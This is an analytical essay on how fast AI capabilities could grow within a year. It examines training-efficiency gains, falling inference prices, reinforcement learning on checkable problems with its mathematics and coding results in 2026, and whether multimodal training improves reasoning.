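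Filtering will also eventually stop producing gains, because developers can only select the best part of the web once. New material for later stages of training, such as practice tasks with checkable answers, looks easier to keep producing, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI systems could help design it.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore helps a developer reproduce an existing ability with less compute, and helps competitors catch up, but it does not by itself give the leading company a more capable model.

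**Number formats and faster code.** Chips work faster when they store each number with fewer bits, and better code keeps more of a chip busy. Both gains have firm limits. A developer who starts with 16-bit numbers can halve their length only four times before reaching one bit, and code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In the speedrun, these savings contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the total gain, although the starting code was already good.

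Gains from faster code are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company adds chips, and delays in moving data between them cut the share of their capacity it uses from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the 60%, training becomes 1.5 times as fast, but an estimate of the company's compute growth that assumed steady 60% use already includes that gain.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important algorithmic improvement, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, saves a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. Better methods are usually assumed to save the same proportion in every run. The researchers trained both types of model with up to about 30 million parameters and compared how quickly each improved with more compute. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest loss target and 29 times as efficient at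 reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

The move from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's also brings a larger gain in larger runs. At the 2023 scale it multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while all the improvements that work equally well at any size together multiply it by only 2.6. Combined with the other improvement that depends on size, these give a total gain of about 3,400 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two improvements that depend on size account for 88% of that gain.

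The yearly figures can therefore show algorithmic progress even when nobody has invented a new algorithm. Suppose developers had adopted Transformers in 2018 and then, for several years, only trained larger models. Each new model would have beaten an LSTM by a wider margin, which the standard method would have counted as steady algorithmic progress. Mixture-of-experts models trained with growing compute become 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but show no progress against ordinary Transformers because they stay twice as efficient.

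The evidence has weaknesses. The study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments and leaves out reasoning training. In early 2026 Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. The speedrun gains also look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute each year, and that they might have looked for different methods if their stock of chips had been fixed.

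Over the next twelve months, companies will keep adding chips and getting these gains. A software explosion would lack the gains that come from larger training runs. It might also struggle to replace them, since Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

### The falling price of running a model

Reducing the computing power needed to run a model matters to the research loop as much as reducing the computing power needed to train one. If a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers today, they can run 3,000 once each researcher needs a third of the computing power. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, models this effect by assuming that the supply of AI research labour rises in proportion to the quality of the software.

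Public prices have fallen very fast. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and several levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. According to an investment newsletter, GSFM's *Inference Cost Of AI Models With GPT-4 Level Of Intelligence Or Higher* (2026), the price of a million tokens from a model at GPT-4's level fell from an initial $60 to $0.05 by January 2026.

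Prices kept falling during 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% over the summer, to $0.20 per million input tokens. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*, OpenAI said in September that its new GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that prices fall more slowly for whole classes of model, halving every 1.1 years for the cheapest class and every 1.55 years for the middle one. Models in each class also improve each year, so these figures understate how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls.

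But a company can also cut prices because it has bought cheaper chips or accepted a smaller profit to win customers. To limit these effects, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked only at openly available models, which many firms compete to run at low margins. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware and found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. That is a much better guide than 40-fold to how quickly the number of AI researchers could grow on a fixed stock of chips.

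Distillation probably explains much of this gain, since each new generation of large models can train better small ones. It also limits the gain's value for research. Three thousand copies of last year's best system may contribute less than a smaller number of this year's, and the hardest problems usually require the newest models and long, expensive reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, inference costs can be high in the short run but should fall quickly once a capability exists.

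### How far efficiency could go

Today's methods are probably far from the best possible, and the usual evidence is the human brain. Someone who heard three words every second, day and night, for 30 years would hear about 3 billion words. The language model Chinchilla was trained on several hundred times as many tokens and still fell far short of an educated adult in most respects. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people also learn from sight, touch and action, and evolution shaped the brain before this learning began. Still, it suggests that a system can learn a great deal from much less text.

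Developers may have made little progress in getting models to learn from fewer examples. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suggests that recent models have improved mainly because companies have given them broader and better data. If so, the models still need about as many examples as before to master a new subject.

Some researchers have used the Chinchilla formula to estimate how far AI could surpass the brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and, by the age of 30, about a billion seconds of experience. If a connection counts as a parameter and a second as a token, the brain gets one token for every 100,000 parameters, whereas Chinchilla got 20 tokens for every parameter. By that standard the brain is far too large for the amount of experience it gets, and a much smaller network that learned for much longer could do as well with far less computing power.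 Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes one such estimate, in which the ideal brain is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years.

James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts that estimate, with good reason. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to Transformers that predict text, and nobody knows whether its exponents hold for brains or for networks so small relative to their training. The training would also require a source of a million years of useful experience.

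The eventual limit on software efficiency is little guide to progress in the next twelve months, even if that limit is very distant. If efficiency tripled every year, developers would take 25 years to achieve the 10¹²-fold gain that Davidson and colleagues allow for, and if it rose tenfold every year, they would take 12. An explosion would require a far higher rate. If normal progress is threefold a year, fitting ten years of it into one would multiply efficiency by about 59,000. Ho estimates a roughly 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year if AI takes over AI research.

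## New reasoning methods: training on checkable problems and thinking for longer

Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They are trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and code. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 model, which made it easy for others to copy. Both o1 and R1 are now well behind the best models, but reinforcement learning on checkable problems has remained central to later models.

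### How the training works

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts:

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with automatic tests.
2. The model makes a group of attempts, often 16. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
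4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts become less likely.
5. The updated model goes on to new problems, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

The fourth step is known as a group-relative update. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write it in terms of each attempt's advantage:

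advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so rare successes get more weight.

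A cap stops a single lucky attempt from changing the model too much. For each token, the training program divides the new probability by the old one and tries to increase this quantity:

min(ratio × advantage, capped ratio × advantage)

With a cap of 1.2, a token whose probability starts at 0.40 in a correct attempt contributes 1.73 at first and 2.08 once its probability reaches 0.48. Raising the probability further does not increase its contribution in that round.

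If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. The method is also inefficient. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so training also reinforces any pointless detours in a correct attempt. The check provides at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to 10,000 tokens, whereas pretraining provides a signal at every token.

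DeepSeek trained a pretrained model on checkable problems without first showing it any worked solutions, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

### What extra thinking buys

A trained model can do better on a problem by using more inference compute, most simply by reasoning for longer, which gives it time to try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed accuracy on the AIME rising in a roughly straight line as the model used more compute. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

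A developer can also run many attempts in parallel and choose among them. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each. It solved 83% when it gave the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose from 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, solved 12%. Making 64 attempts instead of one raised the score by nine percentage points, far less than the training did.

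Parallel attempts work best when a program can recognise a correct answer, because one success is then enough. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family solved 3.8% of problems on a puzzle task called BoxNet with one attempt and 34% with 1,024. If every problem had been equally hard, eleven attempts would have reached 34%. Most of the successes must therefore have come from a minority of the problems, and many of the others remained unsolved after about a thousand attempts.

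Teams of agents get further because they can divide a problem and build on each other's partial results. OpenAI has used groups of 10,000 agents on mathematics. Each additional agent raises the cost, but it is less clear how much each one improves the results. Ord has asked whether an AI system gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person gains from ten times the time.

### Results in mathematics and coding by late 2026

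Mathematics suits these methods because a program can check a proof line by line. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, have solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. In mid-2025, the headline was still AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

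On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. In the following days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

A typical result in the release took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it was set. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 were cheaper still, according to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model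 Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000.

Counts of solved problems can mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a well-known list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. People had solved some of these years earlier, but the list had not been updated. The risk is smaller with famous problems, because experts would usually know of an existing solution. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for the results in OpenAI's October release, though he expects some to follow once mathematicians have absorbed the ideas.

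Code is also easy to check, because a developer can run it against tests. This has helped AI translate a 500,000-line program in under two weeks and search for security flaws. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that on cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on, reports marked as AI-assisted make up most of the increase in disclosed flaws this year. For Firefox and Microsoft products, only a small share of the increase is credited to AI. Growth is also slower among severe flaws, and much slower among flaws that attackers have exploited. AI has therefore raised the number of discoveries more than their importance, at least in security.

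### Whether the training adds ability or only brings it out

The best-known objection to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is that it mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after the training in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

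The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models, which had had only pretraining, overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score for a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts fell steadily.

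Lucky guesses could have produced this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. The base models also gave high probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote. However, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning (distillation) beat its base model at every number of attempts.

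However, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues found that the comparison between trained and base models can change when researchers grade the reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the order of the training problems can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

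Cheng and colleagues found both results in one study. In mathematics, their trained models usually did better than the base models with one attempt and worse with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, training the Qwen model on mathematics raised its score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

They also sorted the model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. After training, the model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. On one programming question, the base model compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have found that search. Cheng and colleagues prove that training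 can widen a model's range just by making rare strategies more common, so even the BoxNet gain does not show that the model learned a new strategy.

The dispute matters less to the research loop than it may seem, because reliability is valuable in itself. A correct idea that comes up once in a thousand attempts is of little use to a researcher who can't tell which attempt it was. A system can also make substantial progress by rearranging known ideas. OpenAI's October release, six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, included a major partial result on the same problem. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on that result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

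But if Yue and colleagues are right, the gains from this training will end once it has brought out what the base model can do. Further progress would then require a better base model, and so more pretraining.

### How the returns scale

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how performance improves with reinforcement learning. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

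R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, C is the compute spent, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 chip-hours and B equal to 1 scores 40% at 10,000 chip-hours, 52% at 40,000 and 57.6% at 160,000. The first fourfold increase in compute adds 12 percentage points, and the second adds only 5.6.

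Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. The ceiling depends on the model, method and set of problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Better pretraining and better reasoning training therefore reinforce each other.

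Predictions are less reliable outside the subject a model was trained on. When Cheng and colleagues nearly doubled the compute in two of their runs, the mathematics scores stayed close to the forecast, but the coding and planning scores were more erratic. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving at a steady rate, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

Toby Ord is more pessimistic about how much compute reinforcement learning needs. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. In *How well does RL scale*, the online version of the essay, he extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and earlier research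 suggests that a similar gain would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since the increase in reinforcement-learning compute must be the square of the increase in inference compute, an equally large step would take about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this are limited. OpenAI's charts cover only a few models, and an estimate that multiplies two uncertain ratios could be wrong by a large factor.

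Ord (2025) also argues that most of the recent gains came from longer reasoning. He divides the improvement on three benchmarks into the part that a trained model achieves with little extra thinking and the part that comes from letting it think for longer. He attributes 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains to longer thinking. If he is right, users must pay for much of the progress again each time they run the model.

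Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that bigger tasks naturally take more tokens. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he proposes comparing the cost of the AI with the cost of a person doing the same work. Suppose an older model spends $5 on tasks that would cost $100 if people did them, and a newer one spends $50 on tasks that would cost $1,000. The newer model thinks for ten times as long, but both models cost 5% as much as a person. Greenblatt's measure is better for the research loop because what matters there is how much human research a given amount of computing power can replace.

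### The argument that the speed-up happens only once

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute. Khatri and colleagues report that for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental first version of R1, it used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. These increases were possible because the total was small. A tenfold increase from 3.75% brings reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pretraining compute, and another would bring it to 375%. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

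A commentary from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, concludes from this that the recent pace is temporary. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every three and a half months instead of every seven, and the author expected it to return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027. The gains would remain, so two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise be. One reader pointed out that horizons measured at 80% success already seemed to have returned to the slower rate after o3, though from a higher level.

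By Ord's figures, the slowdown could be sharp. If reinforcement-learning compute grows fivefold a year, in line with the largest training runs, a year's growth would improve performance about as much as multiplying inference compute by 2.2. That is about 12% of a step such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while fivefold growth in pretraining compute would provide about 35%.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't give a date, because companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. It also leaves out better methods, which can raise the ceiling without more computing power. The surge of mathematical results between August and November 2026 came well after the first large increases, so if progress has begun to slow, it has not yet slowed in mathematics. For a one-year forecast, the argument is mainly useful as a warning against assuming the pace since 2024 will last. That pace may continue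 for another year, but sustaining it longer would probably take another advance as large as this one.

Reasoning without written text is one candidate for another jump. A model that reasons in words must reduce its working to a single token at every step. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input, so it can keep several possibilities open at once. Hao and colleagues at Meta tested this on GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). On logic puzzles that required searching through many paths, GPT-2 solved 97% with latent reasoning and 77.5% with written reasoning, and latent reasoning took far fewer steps. On grade-school mathematics, latent reasoning did worse, scoring 34% against 43%. These mixed results from a 2019 model are no basis for expecting another jump within a year.

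### Tasks without an answer key

Most valuable work can't be marked by a program, so much depends on whether skill at checkable problems carries over to other work. The evidence is mixed even among tasks that researchers can mark. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a model from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but this was a poor guide to their results elsewhere, because on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped the Qwen model with code but did not make it better at everything.

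Ord applies the same doubt to mathematics. *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* argues that proof, like calculation before it, is only one part of the subject, and that choosing what to prove can be half the work or more. A single line of a journal page could hold more different mathematical statements than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that proved one every microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by working through them all, nor would one that judged how interesting each statement was. Mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the good questions. Nobody has a good benchmark for that skill, so developers have no reward to train it with.

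Ord ranks inventing new fields higher still. The central ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry needed no advanced mathematics. Someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, but it took two thousand years for anyone to think of them. Ord allows that AI may learn to do such work soon, but as of August 2026 he saw very little evidence that it could. The famous results since then do little to change this, because they concern problems that people had posed long before.

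Dwarkesh Patel accepts most of this but argues that it hardly matters for AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he notes that AI settled a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without any of the abilities Ord finds missing. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures, whereas AI companies want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Working persistently through thousands of well-defined ideas, and combining techniques from neighbouring fields, would therefore be worth more in machine learning than in mathematics. As an example, Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because researchers already had the main ideas.

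Patel's argument is stronger for the research loop. A program can score much of AI research, for example by computing a trained model's loss, and a system that is good at lowering that loss doesn't need to found a new field. But the Transformer example relies on hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had many ideas they could have combined, and they didn't know which combination would still work in models thousands of times larger. Testing a training method also takes much more computation than checking a proof, because it can require a large training run.

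One mathematician's experience suggests how much unautomated steps can limit the productivity gain from AI. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight writes that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates an overall productivity gain of only about 50%. Coming up with ideas for theorems and organising the results still take time. With a 50% gain, the same work takes two-thirds as long, so even if AI had cut the time for some steps to zero, those steps would have made up only a third of the original working time.

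## Multimodal training: whether images, sound and video make models more intelligent

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Some people expect multimodal training to speed up AI progress sharply, for three reasons. Video could provide new training data as good text runs short. Training on images and video could help a model better connect words to what they refer to, and so improve its reasoning. A model that can process images can also do work that a text-only model can't, such as operating a computer through its screen.

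### How a model takes in an image or a video

A language model turns each token of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and processes the vectors in order. To add an image, a developer must turn it into vectors of the same length. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) used images of 224 by 224 pixels and cut each one into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, making 256 patches in 16 rows of 16. Each patch consists of 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels, with three colour values each), which the model multiplies by a table of learned weights to get one vector. The 256 vectors then enter the model alongside the vectors for the text, so the model can relate the word "dog" to the patches that show a dog.

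A video is a series of such images. Sound needs a different converter. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used one that produces 50 tokens per second of speech.

Most developers start with a language model that is already trained. They attach a vision encoder, a separate network that has already learned from images, and train the two together on pictures with text. Native multimodal training uses one model that learns from text and images together from the beginning. Shukor's team trained 457 native models, some with a separate vision encoder and some that took in image patches almost directly. The direct design did slightly better with little compute, and the two designs reached about the same loss as compute increased.

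### Video as a substitute for text

*Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that the world's video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion text tokens, or 2.6 times the indexed web. A developer that had already used the whole indexed web would have 3.6 times as much data if it added all of this video. If the need for data keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, that is enough for about 19 months. This calculation assumes that video teaches a model as much as the equivalent amount of text, which is very unlikely.

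Video is far more repetitive than text. Hwang's team turned 6.99 million clips of 16 frames each into 64.4 billion tokens, or about 576 tokens per frame. They used only one frame every five seconds, so a minute of video came to about 6,900 tokens. A lecturer speaking continuously says about 150 words a minute, or 200 text tokens. The pictures take up about 35 times as many tokens as the transcript, although the transcript usually contains most of what the lecture teaches. At 30 frames per second, the same minute would come to about a million tokens, and almost every frame would repeat the one before it.

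The team's experiment suggests that most of the video added little. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, to predict the next piece of each clip, with no captions. They then gave this model and a copy without video training the same training on images with text. The video-trained model scored 5.1 points higher on image benchmarks and 2.9 points higher on video benchmarks. These gains came in the first 30% of the video training, or about 47,000 hours of footage, after which its average scores moved by less than half a point. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) reports a similar plateau for a video generator trained on visual puzzles, whose score rose from 0.41 to 0.77 over the first 400,000 examples and then levelled off.

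If 30% of the world's video is useful, it is equivalent to about 400 trillion text tokens, and the 19 months shrink to about nine. This estimate is crude, because a larger model might have kept learning from the other 70%, and Hwang's team could not tell whether their model had learned from motion or would have gained as much from still pictures. The video training raised the average score on 14 text benchmarks only from 48.0 to 48.9, which is more discouraging for the one-year claim.

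Video also requires a lot of compute. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text and visual data models of different sizes should get. By their estimate, the ratio of visual data to text should rise 51-fold as a model grows from one billion to one trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, their figures imply a smaller rise, of about tenfold.

Training on images of documents may be a better use of compute than training on video. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same scientific papers, either as extracted text or as images of the pages. The images took about 20 billion tokens and the text about 80 billion. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions posed entirely in text, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 77.8% with neither kind of training, 76.2% after training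 on the extracted text and 79.3% after training on the images. The images' advantage came from pages with many figures, equations and tables, and it disappeared on pages that were mostly text. Developers can therefore get a little more out of papers they already have, but a gain of one or two points over the starting model is not a new source of rapid progress.

### Whether seeing improves reasoning in text

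Early results were mixed. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) compared neural networks that process text, some trained with images and some without. Those trained with images did better on language tasks that require visual imagination, but worse on other language tasks.

Aghajanyan's team proposed a formula for when two kinds of data help each other and when they compete for a model's capacity:

combined loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

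N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula. C is the largest possible gain from training on both kinds of data together, and the last two terms are the penalty for learning both in one model. That penalty shrinks as the model and its data grow, so combining two kinds of data can hurt a small model but help a large one. The team used smaller runs to predict that the gain and the penalty would balance for speech and text at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on slightly more data, and it did better than separate models for speech and text. Speech is a favourable case, though, because it consists of words.

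Including images in training does not seem to make loss fall much faster as compute grows. In experiments by Shukor and colleagues, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.049. For GPT-3, which learned only from text, the exponent was −0.048. If images made extra compute much more useful, the multimodal exponent should be clearly more negative.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained models on 250 billion tokens of text, either alone or with up to 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. Their largest model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, averaged 44.8% on 16 text benchmarks when trained on text alone and 46.0% when also trained on images. The gain was larger on questions about mazes and maps described in words, where the score rose from 36.0% to 41.4%.

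Those scores are noisy. The text-only model scored 40.3% on the same spatial questions shortly before the end of its training. On a set of hard reasoning problems, the model trained with images was ahead at the second-to-last measurement and behind at the last. The spatial advantage is still believable, because it appeared in several of the larger models and grew with model size. But the images used compute that could have gone to text. At the highest share of images, a developer would need about 17% more compute to reach the same text loss as with text alone. If compute grows fivefold a year, that delays the developer by about five weeks.

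In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in models' internal representations. They subtracted a model's average representation of images from its average representation of text to get a direction in its internal space, then removed that direction while the model answered text-only questions. Chameleon-7B, a multimodal model, became 27.6 percentage points less accurate on spatial problems about following directions and 5.6 points more accurate on formal logic problems. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. Removing the direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered its accuracy on the same spatial problems by only two points.

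Chameleon therefore relies on an internal direction shaped by images when it reads about movement through space. This does not show that it reasons better than a text-only model, which can solve the same problem another way. Text-only Qwen models already depended on a similar internal direction, and visual training strengthened it.

Adding vision to a trained language model can make it worse at text. Qwen3-1.7B solved 73% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems before it was trained on images with text. Afterward it solved 50%, or 55% if it had first been trained on video. Developers can reduce such losses by mixing ordinary text into the training. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) finds that further training on text alone does much less damage than adding vision. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports that the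 original language model sometimes reasons better than the multimodal model built on it.

Skill seems to transfer more readily from language to vision than from vision to language. Across 17 models, *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.79 between the scores of multimodal models and those of the language models inside them, but the models also differed in many other ways. *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (2026) changed only the language model and found that newer ones improved reasoning about images but hardly improved basic perception. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), training on text-only reasoning problems improved reasoning about sound and video more than training on sound and video did, and used less compute.

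A company that wants a better reasoner within a year would therefore usually do better to spend its compute on text.

### Screens, charts and other things models misread

Vision adds to what a model can do, and models' visual skills still have a lot of room to improve. METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times longer for software tasks than for work on a computer screen, a gap of five to seven doublings. If screen skills improved as fast as software skills recently have, doubling every three and a half months, they would reach today's software level in about one and a half to two years.

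Models handle the same information less well when it arrives as a picture instead of text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) gave models identical questions as ordinary text and as images of that text. Ovis2.5-9B, a small open model, scored only one point lower on perception questions when the text became an image, but 9.4 points lower on reasoning questions and 15.7 lower on questions that required outside knowledge. Apparently, it could read the words in the images but made less use of them.

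Models also make many mistakes on charts and the timing of events. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, even the version of Qwen 3.5 trained on page images answered only 62% of the questions correctly in a demanding chart test, compared with 87% in a test of mathematics with pictures. Hwang and colleagues reported in October 2026 that their model scored 53% on detailed questions about the timing of events in videos. Video training raised that score by only 1.5 points, the smallest gain on any of their four video benchmarks. These are open models, some very small, and the best commercial systems probably make fewer mistakes. The scores are therefore a better guide to which visual tasks are hard than to how often the leading models fail at them.

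Better screen skills would let AI do much more office work and help it use research software that has no text interface. They matter less to AI research, most of which a model can do through code and text. For example, a model that misreads a graph of training loss can load the underlying numbers instead.

### Spiegel's and LeCun's objections

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that combining text, images and actions in one model will not produce human-level AI in the near term. Spiegel reasons that many problems can't be solved by manipulating symbols. People can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, for example, but can't sweep a floor that way. A language model may seem to understand physical things because it has learned an enormous number of rules about words. It could learn as a rule of grammar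 that "the fridge is in the apple" is a bad sentence, without learning how large fridges are.

Spiegel thinks adding images doesn't solve this if developers train a separate network for each kind of data and then join them. Words, sights and actions connect in too many ways for that, since one picture can have many correct captions and a person can carry out one instruction in many ways. Spiegel prefers a single perception system for text, images and video, in a machine that learns by acting. Another objection is that today's models copy concepts people have already formed instead of learning to form new ones.

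Later evidence supports some of this. Native models come closer to the single system Spiegel wants, and they match or slightly beat models with a separate encoder, but so far they have not reasoned much better in text. The claim that language models learn only rules about words is harder to defend. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) found that models acquire knowledge useful for vision from text alone, and that reasoning skills learned from text carry over to images. That is hard to explain if the models learned only grammar, though a large enough collection of rules of thumb might produce the same result.

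Spiegel's definition of human-level AI also includes repairing cars and preparing food, but the research loop needs neither. The objection about new concepts is more serious for the loop and resembles Toby Ord's doubts about whether AI can invent new fields of mathematics.

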